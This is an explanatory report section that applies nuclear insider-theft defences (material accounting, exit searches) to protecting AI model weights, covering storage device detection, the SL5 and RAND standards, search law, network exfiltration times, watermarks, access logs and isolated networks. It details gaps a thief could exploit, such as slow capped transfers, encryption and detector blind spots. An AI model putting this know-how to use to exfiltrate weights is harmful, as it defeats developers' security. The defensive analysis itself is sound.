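### Material accounting as the second line of defence

Material accounting means measuring the stock of nuclear material at intervals to see whether any is missing. It can find a loss that exit searches fail to catch, whatever route the thief took. A plant usually combines quick checks of records and containers with a slower physical inventory. Durán and Wyss list representative intervals.

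| Check | Interval |
|---|---|
| Plan of the day | 1 day |
| Daily administrative check | 1 day |
| Reconciliation of forms | 3 days |
| Process call | 15 days |
| Physical inventory | 30 days |
| Department of Energy audit | 365 days |

The time between inventories affects how small an amount the exit search must detect. Suppose that losing an amount *Q* would be serious, and that a thief can make *k* trips before the next inventory. To steal *Q* in that time, the thief must carry an average of at least *Q*/*k* per trip, so the search must be good at detecting that amount. Halving the time between inventories halves *k* and doubles the amount per trip, which makes the theft easier to detect.

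The NRC applies this reasoning to the metal detector. The detector's alarm level should correspond to the amount of metal that could hide a gradual theft until the thief has removed a formula quantity, before the inventory shows the loss. A plant therefore needs to know how well its material accounting works to set up its exit search properly.

Accounting has errors of its own, partly because people do much of it. *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries* (Durán and Wyss, 2012) uses estimates of human error from nuclear power plants. Someone who checks a routine task against written material misses 10% of errors. A check that involves active participation, such as a special measurement, misses 1%. A second person who checks a colleague's routine work misses half. These estimates are for plant operators looking for mistakes, and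 a thief who covers the traces would presumably be harder to catch.

Repeated checks by the same people are not independent either. Someone who overlooked a discrepancy on Monday is more likely than a newcomer to overlook it on Tuesday. Durán and Wyss represent this with a number *a*. If a check fails with probability *P*, the next check fails with probability

(1 + *aP*) ÷ (*a* + 1)

When *a* is very large, the failure probability stays at *P*, so the checks are independent. When *a* = 0, it becomes 1 after the first failure, so if one check misses a loss, later checks will also miss it. Subtracting the expression from 1 shows that each failure multiplies the chance of detection by *a* ÷ (*a* + 1). The table applies this to a daily check that has a 2% chance of finding a loss on the first day.

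| Dependence between checks | *a* | Chance of finding the loss within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 45% |
| Low | 19 | 27% |
| Moderate | 6 | 13% |
| High | 1 | 4% |
| Complete | 0 | 2% |

Thirty weak checks can therefore be useful together or have almost no effect. Using different people or a different method may work better than having the same person check more often.

### A race between the thief and the inventory

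Durán and Wyss combine accounting with exit searches by treating an insider theft as a race. The thief takes the material from its place and then has to move it out through one or more guarded boundaries, perhaps with long pauses between steps, while the plant carries out its regular checks. If a check shows that material is missing while it is still on the site, the plant goes on alert, and guards at the remaining exits have a better chance of finding it.

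The probability that accounting wins the race is a sum over the days of the theft. For each day *i*, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that a check finds the loss if earlier checks did not, *u<sub>i</sub>* the chance that no earlier check found it, and *r<sub>i</sub>* the chance that the material has not yet left. Then

probability of detection in time = the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* × *u<sub>i</sub>* × *r<sub>i</sub>* over all days

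If the independent daily check has a 2% chance of success and a thief is equally likely to leave with the material on any of 30 days, the check would find the loss within the month 45% of the time, but before the material leaves only about 26% of the time. Durán and Wyss likewise report a more than tenfold improvement over the initial 2%. If the thief leaves on the first day, the check runs only once before the material is gone, so the method is most useful for slow or interrupted thefts. Durán and Wyss consider older methods adequate for abrupt ones.

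An exit search is more likely to find stolen material during an alert. Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds the material half the time in normal conditions and 90% of the time during an alert. If accounting raises the alert in time in 26% of cases, the overall chance of stopping the material is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.9, or about 60%. Neither defence is strong in this example, and the accounting check is very weak on any single day, but adding it to the exit search raises the chance of stopping the material by about ten percentage points.

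Accounting can also detect a theft after the material has gone. *Evaluating late detection capability against diverse insider adversaries* describes a model of this late detection that assigns probabilities to each kind of insider and each kind of check, and allows for attempts to cover up the loss. Late detection is worse than an alarm at the door, but it can still stop a protracted theft before the thief has enough material for a weapon, and the authorities can start looking for what was taken while they may still be able to recover it. Accounting detects a theft only if material is missing from the store, because an inventory compares what is there with what should be there.

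## Searching people for storage devices

Someone who steals weights on a drive, like someone who steals plutonium, has to carry an object across the site boundary. An AI company can therefore copy much of the nuclear exit search, including the alarmed side doors, the checks on goods and the repeat passes after an alarm. Radiation detectors won't find the drive, though, because it gives off no radiation when switched off. Guards have to look for metal, plastic and silicon, which most people also carry in their keys, watches and phones.

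### How small the object can be

A one-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, or 0.5 TB in a four-bit version. By the end of 2025, manufacturers sold every common type of storage device in capacities large enough to hold such a model.

| Device | Approximate size | Large capacity on sale in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| microSD memory card | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | 2 TB |
| Phone | 163 × 78 × 9 mm | 2 TB |
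| Portable solid-state drive | 65 × 50 × 10 mm | 8 TB |
| Laptop | 355 × 250 × 17 mm | 8 TB |
| 2.5-inch data-centre drive | 100 × 70 × 15 mm | about 120 TB |

A card about the size of a fingernail can easily hold the four-bit version, and a single data-centre drive can hold about 60 copies of the full model. At full precision, a model five times as large would no longer fit on a card but would fit on two portable drives.

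Someone who steals uranium gradually can be caught on any of many trips past the detector, but someone who steals model weights on a drive needs only one trip. A search that catches half of the people carrying drives would let half of these thefts succeed.

Copying data onto a storage device takes longer than carrying the device out. Writing 2 TB takes about five and a half hours on a card that accepts 100 megabytes per second, and about half an hour on a portable drive that accepts 1,000. A colleague in the room or someone monitoring a camera on the rack therefore has much more time to notice something than a guard at the door, who has only a few seconds.

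### What the detectors respond to

A walk-through metal detector sends pulses of current through coils in its frame. The changing magnetic field induces small currents in any conductor that passes through, and the coils detect the field those currents produce. The strength of the response depends on the size, shape, orientation and type of the metal. A memory card has only thin conductors and contacts, so it is harder to detect than a laptop. Operators can raise the sensitivity, but buckles, zips and shoes will then set off more alarms.

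Ferromagnetic detectors are passive sensors that measure the surrounding magnetic field and register a disturbance when iron, nickel or a magnet moves past. Hospitals use them to keep steel objects away from MRI scanners, and prisons use them to look for phones. They ignore aluminium and copper, which prevents some alarms from harmless objects. Phones have magnets in their speakers and spinning hard disks have strong ones, but solid-state drives and memory cards contain little magnetic material, so they produce a much weaker signal.

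Imaging systems show the shapes of objects. An X-ray machine for bags measures how much radiation each part of the contents absorbs, and an operator looks for the outline of a circuit board among chargers, headphones and other electronics. Body scanners at airports mostly use millimetre waves, a type of radio wave that passes through clothing and reflects off skin. Software marks places where the reflection looks unusual, but it can't tell a drive from a wallet. The waves do not penetrate the body, and the scanners do not show the inside of a bag.

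Another instrument, the non-linear junction detector, looks for electronics as such. It transmits a radio signal and listens for echoes at multiples of the original frequency. Semiconductor junctions, the building blocks of chips, produce such echoes because the current through them is not proportional to the voltage. For small voltages it is roughly

*i* = *a*₁*v* + *a*₂*v*² + *a*₃*v*³

If the signal makes the voltage vary as cos ω*t*, the squared term contributes cos² ω*t* = ½(1 + cos 2ω*t*), which oscillates at twice the transmitted frequency. The cubed term adds a signal at three times the frequency. A plain piece of metal produces almost no signal at either frequency. Corroded joints between metals produce one mainly at three times the frequency, so operators compare the two echoes to tell these joints from electronics. The method works on devices that are switched off. Specialists use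 it at close range to search rooms for hidden microphones. On a person, it would also respond to an access badge, a car key or a hearing aid.

Police forces also use dogs to find storage devices. A chemist at Connecticut's state forensic laboratory identified triphenylphosphine oxide, a compound present in many of these devices, and trainers taught dogs to recognize its smell. A dog can search a room or a line of bags quickly, but phones and laptops can contain the compound too.

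None of these methods can read what is on the device. A blank card and a card full of weights have the same metal, outline, semiconductors and smell. To read the contents, an examiner has to connect the device to a computer, and may see only random-looking data if the owner has encrypted it.

### How little the published tests tell

There are few public figures on how often these methods find a drive or card on a person. MSP Channel's *Orion DataGuard enhances security for hyperscale data centres* describes an automated entry system that combines "digital-media detection" with a weapons search, biometric identity checks and sensors against tailgating (following an authorised person through a door). This is a product description rather than a trial, and a buyer would need to know the smallest device the system finds, how often it finds a device of that size, and how many innocent people it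 stops. The public evidence on dogs comes largely from police accounts of successful searches, which cannot be used to work out how many devices the dogs missed.

Some figures exist for airport searches, although these look for other objects. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. ProPublica reported in 2011 that millimetre-wave scanners had a false alarm rate of 54% in a German trial. At that rate, guards at an exit used by 1,000 people a day would have to check 540 of them by hand. Neither figure applies directly to a data centre, because the testers were specialists who knew the procedures and the scanners' software has since improved. But both suggest that a search can perform far worse in use than its equipment does on a test bench.

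A search also works only if the machine raises an alarm and the guard who follows up finds the device. If the machine raises an alarm for 90% of carriers, and the guard finds the device in 80% of those cases, the search catches 72% of carriers. In at least one of the US airport tests, the machine raised the alarm but the pat-down missed the object.

An AI company could fill the gap with its own trials, modeled on the NRC's test for metal detectors. Staff would carry the smallest device that matters through every part of the detector's opening, mixed in with other people leaving so that the guards don't know a test is under way. By the same calculation as for the plutonium test, a site must succeed in all 59 of 59 attempts to show with 95% confidence that it finds more than 95% of test carriers, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The result applies only to the devices and carrying methods that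 the testers tried.

### Why a ban matters more than the detector

A detector sensitive enough to find a memory card will also find phones. If staff may carry phones, the alarm will sound each time someone walks through with one, and the guard cannot tell what the phone holds. When the company bans devices at the entrance, any device found at the exit is evidence that something has gone wrong.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference. The odds that a leaver is a thief, after the search has found a device, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

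P(find a device | thief) ÷ P(find a device | innocent person)

If everyone carries a phone, a search is about equally likely to find one on a thief and on an innocent person, so finding one is almost no evidence of theft. Suppose instead that devices are banned, and that a search finds one on 80% of thieves and on one in 1,000 innocent people leaving, who has forgotten a pair of wireless earphones. A find is then 800 times as likely with a thief as with an innocent person. But if one exit in a million is a theft, the chance that a find indicates theft is still only about 1 in 1,250. Guards should therefore treat almost every find as an honest mistake, and a company that dismissed people on the spot would mostly dismiss people who had forgotten they were carrying a device.

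Guards at such an exit only have to stop the device from leaving until a specialist has examined it, or destroy it if the rules allow. They do not need to decide whether the person carrying it is a thief. This works whether the device is full, blank or encrypted. With 1,000 people leaving each day, guards would find a device on about one innocent person a day instead of 1,000, so somebody could look into each case.

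To enforce the ban, a company would also need to search people at the entrance and provide lockers outside. The entrance search finds devices that people brought by mistake before they set off alarms at the exit, and gives guards another chance to find a drive that someone plans to fill. The company would have to register hearing aids, insulin pumps and other medical devices in advance. The ban would also cover a voice recorder like the one alleged in the OpenAI case.

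Exempting senior staff from searches is harder to justify. Snell lists exemption from searches and metal detectors among the kinds of authority that can make a nuclear insider more dangerous. If an executive can walk around the detector, a storage device can leave with them undetected.

The ban also has to apply wherever the weights are stored. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, reported that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. An employee with such a laptop takes the weights home every evening with the company's permission, so a guard who finds the laptop has no reason to be suspicious.

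### Secure rooms and spot checks

Governments have for decades banned devices from rooms used for secret work, which in the United States are called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe the usual arrangement in an opinion piece on borrowing security practices for AI. People hand over their phones and belongings as they enter. The room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, armed guards protect it, and staff regularly inspect it for devices left behind.

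Volkov and colleagues propose secure rooms for outside auditors, who need full access to a model to test it properly but might leak it. One of their examples is the Mistral leak, in which an employee of a partner company apparently released a model that Mistral had shared. A secure room would have helped where a search at Mistral's own door would not, because the partner's staff would have had to come to the weights instead of receiving the files. The main drawback may be lost work. Volkov and colleagues think the rooms could easily be cost-effective, but leave open whether they would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

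US intelligence agencies have traditionally relied on spot checks of people leaving their facilities. DCID 6/9, the manual that governed SCIFs until 2010, called for procedures to inspect people, their property and their vehicles at entrances or exits. Agencies could inspect everyone or pick people at random, and could check only visitors or staff as well. Press reports in 2016 described exit checks at the National Security Agency as random and mostly limited to bags.

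Random searches deter some people and cost little, but they are a weak defence against a single trip. If guards search one in 20 people leaving and find the device 90% of the time, they have a 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, chance of catching a thief on any one trip. Over 29 trips, the chance of catching the thief at least once rises to about 74%, so random searches can work against someone who takes papers home every week. A thief who can fit a full model on one drive needs only one trip, and has a better than 95% chance of getting through.

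### Exit screening at data centres

According to Microsoft's *Datacenter physical access security*, everyone leaving the floor of its data centres, where the servers stand, goes through full-body metal detection and then a final checkpoint before leaving the building. People may bring only approved devices onto the floor, and cameras watch the front and back of every rack. Microsoft's *Azure layered approach to physical security* describes the same metal detection on the way in.

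Microsoft's data centre screening is the closest existing match to a nuclear exit. People are screened in both directions, only listed objects are permitted, and there is a second check further out. Microsoft says the device rule is meant to reduce the risk of unauthorised data entering or leaving. It describes the procedure, but not how small a device the screening can find. Most AI researchers never pass through this exit, because they work in ordinary offices and reach the data centre's machines over a network.

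### What the SL5 draft and RAND's levels require

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would extend strict rules to offices. Any system with network access to the protected weights must be in a Red Zone, a room built to ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and the room may not contain cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest of the draft's five clearance tiers must be continuously escorted by someone who holds it.

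The draft also calls for vestibules at all entry and exit points of a Red Zone, to stop tailgating and the sharing of credentials. A vestibule is a small space between two doors, only one of which can open at a time. The detailed guidance covers identity checks and sensors that detect a second person, but not searches for devices.

The draft does not require people to be searched as they leave. It builds on a NIST catalogue of security controls, which includes an optional control for perimeter checks against "exfiltration of information or removal of system components". The draft selects the catalogue's control for vestibules but not this one, perhaps because the draft covers only measures that organisations must plan years ahead, and a company can introduce searches faster than it can build a room. ICD 705 and its supporting rules might also bring in exit inspections, but the draft adopts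 only an "applicable subset" of those rules, which depends on the threats a company has in mind.

A vestibule would still be a good place for a search. It holds one person at a time, and that person has to stop, so a detector there has longer to measure than one in a walk-through frame. Companies now designing vestibules could leave space for the equipment. *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, recommends involving security staff before a company buys the land.

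RAND's five levels for protecting weights cover devices more thoroughly. The first level relies mainly on the ordinary security of cloud providers' data centres. Each higher level includes the rules of the lower levels and adds the following.

| Level | Rules on devices and storage media |
|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops or other local devices |
| SL3 | Regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, for instance monthly; USB ports disabled for devices without approval |
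| SL4 | No laptops, phones or USB sticks in or near the place that holds the weights; unneeded USB ports removed or filled with epoxy |
| SL5 | Several people review anything that takes data out of an isolated network; nobody works alone; frequent inspection of equipment for drill holes or replaced cables |

None of RAND's security levels explicitly includes searching people as they leave. The closest measure is an option at SL3 that lets engineers work freely with the weights on an isolated computer or network, provided that storage devices do not "enter or leave the room". RAND would limit this access to 50 people. Someone has to enforce the condition at the door, but RAND does not specify how, and it warns that keeping digital technology off people may become harder over time. For the phone ban at SL4, it mentions "various technological options for monitoring" without choosing one. SL5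 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information, which could include exit inspections.

Neither document has a specific search rule, though this gap is perhaps smaller than it seems. The two-person rule and the sealed ports apply while the thief is loading the drive, which takes much longer than walking through a door. But they depend on people following the rules, which is awkward to test. Snell points out that if a site asks one worker to break the two-person rule to see whether the other reports it, the test can create mistrust between them.

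### Ports, disks and approved drives

Closing the ports removes the easiest way to fill a drive. At SL3, software can refuse any USB device that is not on a list. At SL4, no port should be usable unless the work requires it. Volkov and colleagues suggest that laptops staff use outside a secure room should have no USB, printer or HDMI connection, and should serve only as a screen and keyboard for a remote system. The user could still copy what appears on the screen, but slowly and with errors.

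An insider might instead take a disk that already holds the data. Material accounting works here much as it does for plutonium, because a missing disk leaves an empty slot. Every disk has a serial number, and staff can compare the disks in the racks with the inventory. Microsoft tracks each hard disk from its first installation until someone has cleaned and erased it. The record has to include broken disks, because they may still hold readable data until staff destroy them. A site with 100,000 disks, of which 1% fail each year, replaces about three a day. Encryption reduces the value of a stolen disk if the key is stored elsewhere.

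A large model may be spread over several disks, which gives some protection because one disk might contain only part of it. But RAND cautions that in models made up of many specialised parts, a portion of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Whole servers are easier to guard because one with eight AI chips can weigh about 130 kilograms and would leave on a trolley through the goods entrance, where staff can check it against a removal order.

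Some drives have to leave the building for legitimate reasons. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between weight enclaves, the isolated networks that hold the weights, and caps the rate at which data can flow out of each one. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Depending on how a company trains its models, couriers might carry out complete copies of the weights every day. Guards then have to distinguish approved drives from all others, much as a nuclear plant checks each shipment against a schedule. They could compare each drive's serial number and seal with a signed order and confirm that the encryption key travels separately.

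RAND's version of SL5 avoids much of this risk. Media that leave the isolated network can have a capacity of at most 1% of the size of the full weights. For a 2 TB model the limit is 20 GB, which allows a DVD but rules out almost any modern USB stick. Guards could then decide by the type of object without checking its contents. RAND's one exception is for special hardware that stores the weights and runs the model but cannot output the weights, which did not exist when RAND proposed it in 2024.

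### Time, pay and privacy

Searches take time, most of it spent queuing. If 500 people finish work together and each search lasts ten seconds, a single lane needs 83 minutes to clear them and four lanes need 21. If each person leaves twice a day and loses three minutes each time, the company loses 50 working hours a day. SIA holds that checks should add only as much friction as the risk warrants. One way to limit friction is to have fewer people on site. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) treats the data centre as a "factory" with minimal staff on site. RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres also restricts physical access, which RAND counts among the constraints that make the design unsuitable for general use.

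Whether an employer has to pay for the waiting time depends on the law that applies. In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), warehouse workers who filled Amazon orders in Nevada sought pay for the security screening at the end of their shifts. They had to take off their belts, empty their pockets, and walk through metal detectors, which they said took about 25 minutes a day. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Federal law requires pay for activities after a shift only if they are "integral and indispensable" to the work the employer hired the person to do. The Court reasoned that Integrity Staffing had hired the workers to fetch and pack products, and could have dropped the screening without affecting their ability to do so.

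California's Supreme Court reached the opposite result under state law in *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020). Apple required staff at its shops to have their bags and any personal Apple devices searched before they left. Employees estimated that the wait and search usually took five to 20 minutes, and up to 45 on the busiest days. The court held that Apple had to pay for this time because the workers were under its control. They had to stay on the premises, find a manager or guard, and open their bags. Apple argued that they could avoid the search by bringing no bag or iPhone. The court found this unrealistic, citing a remark by Apple's chief executive that people wouldn't think of leaving home without their iPhone. Apple later settled for $29.9 million.

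Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the second case matters more to them. In *Huerta v. CSI Electrical Contractors* (2024), the same court applied similar reasoning to workers who had to wait in their cars for an exit inspection at a solar power site. The rulings have little direct effect on AI researchers, since most receive a salary that does not depend on hours. They mainly concern hourly workers such as technicians, cleaners and some guards, who are also the most likely to work among the servers.

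The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restrains the government, not private companies. A company can usually make consent to searches a condition of entering a secure area. If guards hold or touch someone without consent, however, the company may face claims of false imprisonment or battery. California's constitution also protects privacy against private parties, and courts there weigh how intrusive a search is against the employer's reasons for it. Illinois regulates the collection of biometric data, which is an issue for automated doors that recognise faces or fingerprints. Thiergart and colleagues list both states' laws among the open questions for monitoring staff. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs its agreement before introducing searches at the gate.

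Searching a phone's contents is the most sensitive kind of search. A guard may see medical records, private messages or conversations with a lawyer, and even a thorough search could miss an encrypted file. Storing phones in lockers outside the secure area is cheaper and less intrusive, because the phones never come near the weights and nobody has a reason to search them.

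## Why digital copying escapes a check on people

A search for storage devices can catch only someone who carries one. An employee who sends the weights to a computer elsewhere has no device for the guards to find, even if they search properly. Nuclear sites do not have this problem because plutonium has to be physically moved. Some other differences between plutonium and weights make even searches for carried drives less effective.

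### What a nuclear exit check relies on

Exit checks at nuclear sites work because plutonium and enriched uranium give off a detectable signal, a weapon requires a minimum quantity of material, and any theft leaves the stock short. A site can also put a checkpoint on every route out, and the authorities can recover stolen material if they find it. Model weights meet these conditions less well, and how far they fall short depends on whether the thief carries them out or sends them over a network.

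| Condition | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Weights on a carried drive | Weights sent over a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives off a signal | Yes, gamma rays and neutrons | No, although guards may find the drive | No, although the transfer adds to network traffic |
| Harm needs a minimum quantity | Yes, kilograms | Yes, but it fits in a pocket | Yes, but the thief can send it in small pieces |
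| Taking it leaves a gap in the stock | Yes | Only if the thief takes the company's own disk | No |
| Every route out passes a checkpoint | Yes, on a well-designed site | Yes, if guards search everyone | No |
| The owner can recover it | Yes, if the authorities find it | The drive, but not copies made from it | No |

The minimum quantity helps nuclear security because a thief who takes small amounts must make many trips. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) gives the international thresholds for Category I, the material from which someone could most directly make an improvised weapon, as 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. A thief who carried only half a gram of plutonium at a time, to have an even chance of passing the doorway monitor, would need 4,000 trips to collect 2 kg.

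Weights have a minimum quantity too, since a thief needs most of the file, so a limit on outgoing data can protect them. This minimum is little help to a guard at the door, because a whole model fits on one small drive. Over a network, the thief can split a 2 TB model into two million one-megabyte pieces, each smaller than many photos, and reassemble them without loss.

Recovery matters because it limits the damage when an alarm comes late. Police who find 2 kg of stolen plutonium have taken it back from the thief, but police who find a drive holding stolen weights have removed only one copy and must still find any others, without knowing how many exist. If investigators had a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the rest, they would find all *n* copies with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 35% for ten copies and 4% for thirty.

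*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for US national security policy, the public release of weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, whereas plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, but an outdated model can still do harm.

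### The argument, premise by premise

The remaining three conditions lead to a short argument about network theft.

1. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing.
2. A file emits nothing, and encryption hides what it is.
3. A network transfer does not pass the door.
4. Therefore a check on people cannot detect the transfer, however sensitive the instrument.

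Premise 3 is enough for the conclusion. Someone who has sent the weights over a network has nothing on their body or in their bag that an innocent colleague lacks. For any instrument at the door,

P(alarm | network thief) = P(alarm | innocent person)

The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore exactly 1, so neither an alarm nor the absence of one changes how suspect the person is. A more sensitive instrument raises both probabilities equally, so guards would stop more innocent people but would still be no more likely to stop a network thief than anyone else. In the product *s* × *d*, *s* does not include network thefts, so improving *d* has no effect on them.

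Premises 1 and 2 rule out two ways of repairing the check. A nuclear site whose exit search fails may still notice the loss through material accounting, which calculates

amount missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a thief takes 2 kg from a store of 100 kg, the calculation gives 100 + 0 − 0 − 98 = 2. A thief who copies a model leaves the company with its complete file, so the amount missing is zero, however carefully anyone measures it. The theft changes only the number of copies in the world, which nobody can count from inside the building. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying "trivial for someone with unthrottled access", even for files of several terabytes.

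Premise 1 also makes it hard to know how often theft happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counts do not contradict this, since both companies had chosen to share the models with outsiders, and someone then passed them on. Copying leaves a weight file intact, so checking that the file is still there provides no evidence against theft, though the same check on a plutonium store would provide good evidence. The absence of known cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

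The other fix would be to move the detector from the door to the network cable. That works for radiation, which a detector can pick up wherever the material goes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, depends on such physical evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, notes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and detect traces of nuclear material.

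Weights on a drive leave no comparable trace. Running computers give off weak radio signals that spies can sometimes use to learn what a machine is doing, so Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks and rooms in their draft SL5 standard. But a copy on a switched-off drive gives off no such signals.

On a network, software could in principle compare outgoing data with the weight files. Encryption prevents this, because a good cipher turns any file into bytes that look random to anyone without the key, so encrypted weights look just like an encrypted backup. Premise 2 has a limit, though, because encryption doesn't hide a transfer's size, timing or destination. Someone monitoring the network can use that information, but a guard at the door can't.

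Premise 3 is the easiest to attack because it is true only of computers connected to the outside. A company can make it false by disconnecting them.

### How long a transfer takes without a cap

Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits, so

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A good office or home fibre line carries a billion bits per second (1 Gbit/s). At that speed, sending 1 TB takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives times for three sizes, including the four-bit (0.5 TB) and full (2 TB) versions of a model with one trillion parameters.

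| Speed | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 19 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

These figures assume that the transfer runs continuously at a steady speed and that nobody has capped it. Connections inside data centres are much faster, and copying 1 TB takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. At 1 Mbit/s, which is less than many video calls use, it takes about three months. A thief who can wait that long could therefore take 1 TB without slowing anyone else's work.

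An employee who can sign in remotely might stay at home throughout the transfer, instructing a company machine to send the files directly to a rented server. The home connection would then carry only the typed commands. Exit searches would also miss an employee who works on site, because the files leave over the network. A 93-day transfer covers about 66 working days, each of which could end with a search. Over that many trips, even a weak doorway monitor would almost certainly catch someone stealing plutonium, but the probability of detecting the network transfer is zero at every search, so repeating the search does not help.

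### Watermarks and fingerprints

One reply to premise 2 is that a developer could give the weights a signal. A watermark is a pattern the developer puts into a model, while a fingerprint is one the model already has, such as its answers to a list of odd questions that other models would answer differently. Either can show where a copy came from.

Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published an early method for watermarking weights in 2017. The developer picks a secret table of numbers *X* and a message made of bits. To read bit *j* of the message, an examiner multiplies each weight *w<sub>i</sub>* in one part of the model by the secret number *X<sub>ji</sub>* and adds up the results:

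bit *j* = 1 if Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>* *w<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, an extra penalty pushes the weights towards values for which these sums encode the message, with little effect on the model's performance. An unrelated model would match each bit by chance about half the time, and a whole 64-bit message with probability 2<sup>−64</sup>, or about one in 18 quintillion, so a full match is very strong evidence of origin.

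However, the examiner needs readable weights to do the sum. An encrypted file yields random bits, so the test fails on an encrypted drive at the door or encrypted data in a cable, the two places where it could prevent a loss. Checking fingerprints requires less access, because an examiner can put the odd questions to a suspicious online service and compare the answers. But this works only if the thief lets outsiders use the model, which an intelligence agency running it inside its own buildings would not do.

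Mistral's chief executive said in January 2024 that the leaked copy of the company's model carried a watermark. By then people had downloaded the model from a public website, so the watermark could help establish where the copy came from but could not undo the leak.

Watermarks may still deter some insiders. If each person with access received a slightly different copy, the company could trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Six bits are enough to distinguish 50 people (2⁶ = 64), but a dependable scheme would need many more so that the marks survive later changes to the weights and two colleagues cannot find them by comparing their copies. The risk of being traced should worry an employee who wants to publish the model more than one who sells it to a government that will keep it secret. Personal copies also give the company more files to guard, so a single copy that staff can use but not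 download is better if they can work that way.

### Access logs as an inventory

A company could instead answer premise 1 by using its records to track copies. Computers can log each time a person or program reads the weight files, so in principle the log covers every opportunity to copy them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes something similar. Training a large model takes many teams, so many people get access to the weights. A dedicated team continuously monitors who has access and how each person uses it, looking for anomalies and for access it can withdraw.

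Logs record when a file is read, though, not whether the reader kept a copy. Most reads at an AI company are legitimate and involve the whole file, because a server has to load the weights before it can run the model. If servers load a model 1,000 times a week, a thief's single read adds 0.1% to the total. Once the thief has a copy outside the company's systems, the log won't record any further copies made from it.

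The log must also be complete. Suppose it covers 90% of the ways to read the weights, and reviewers recognise half of the improper reads they see. They would then detect 45% of thefts if thieves chose their methods at random, and fewer if thieves knew where the gaps were. Complete coverage may be hard to achieve. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* cautions that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate IT may be infeasible at the data rates of AI systems. The people who run the logging system are also insiders and could delete evidence. Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper-evident logs, which make such changes visible.

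Logs become much more useful when few people have a reason to read the files. RAND's report points out that most uses of the weights do not require flexible access to all of them, and its lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers the same about most of the work in AI labs. If servers load the model automatically and staff read the files directly only three times a month, a reviewer can ask about every case. A company can also require approval before each read. The SL5 draft calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest clearance tier. The record then works like a nuclear plant's schedule of approved shipments, and the company can use it to stop a theft as well as to investigate one.

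### Forcing thieves back to the door

The most successful objection is to premise 3. If the computers that hold the weights have no outside connection, a thief has to carry the data out, and the exit search becomes valuable again. In the earlier illustration, four thefts in ten went through the door, and the search, which finds the device nine times in ten, detected 36% of all thefts. If isolating the network forced five of the other six thieves to use the door too, the same search would detect 81%.

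Thiergart and colleagues design their standard this way, with no connection between the protected network and the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a different reason. Countries that agreed to limit AI would want to check how each side uses its models, which they could do only if they knew where all the copies were. Under the proposal, the weights would stay in a few physical locations, with insider protections that another party can verify.

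Isolating models is expensive for a company that sells access to them, because customers expect to reach them online at any hour. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is not yet a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A rival can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models. Distillation copies a model's behaviour instead of its weight file, but it also lets a rival take the model's value without anyone passing an exit check.

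The conflict may be less severe for the models that most need protection. The SL5 draft is mainly for a company close to automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using a model internally than from serving it to customers. It could therefore keep its best model offline and sell a weaker one.

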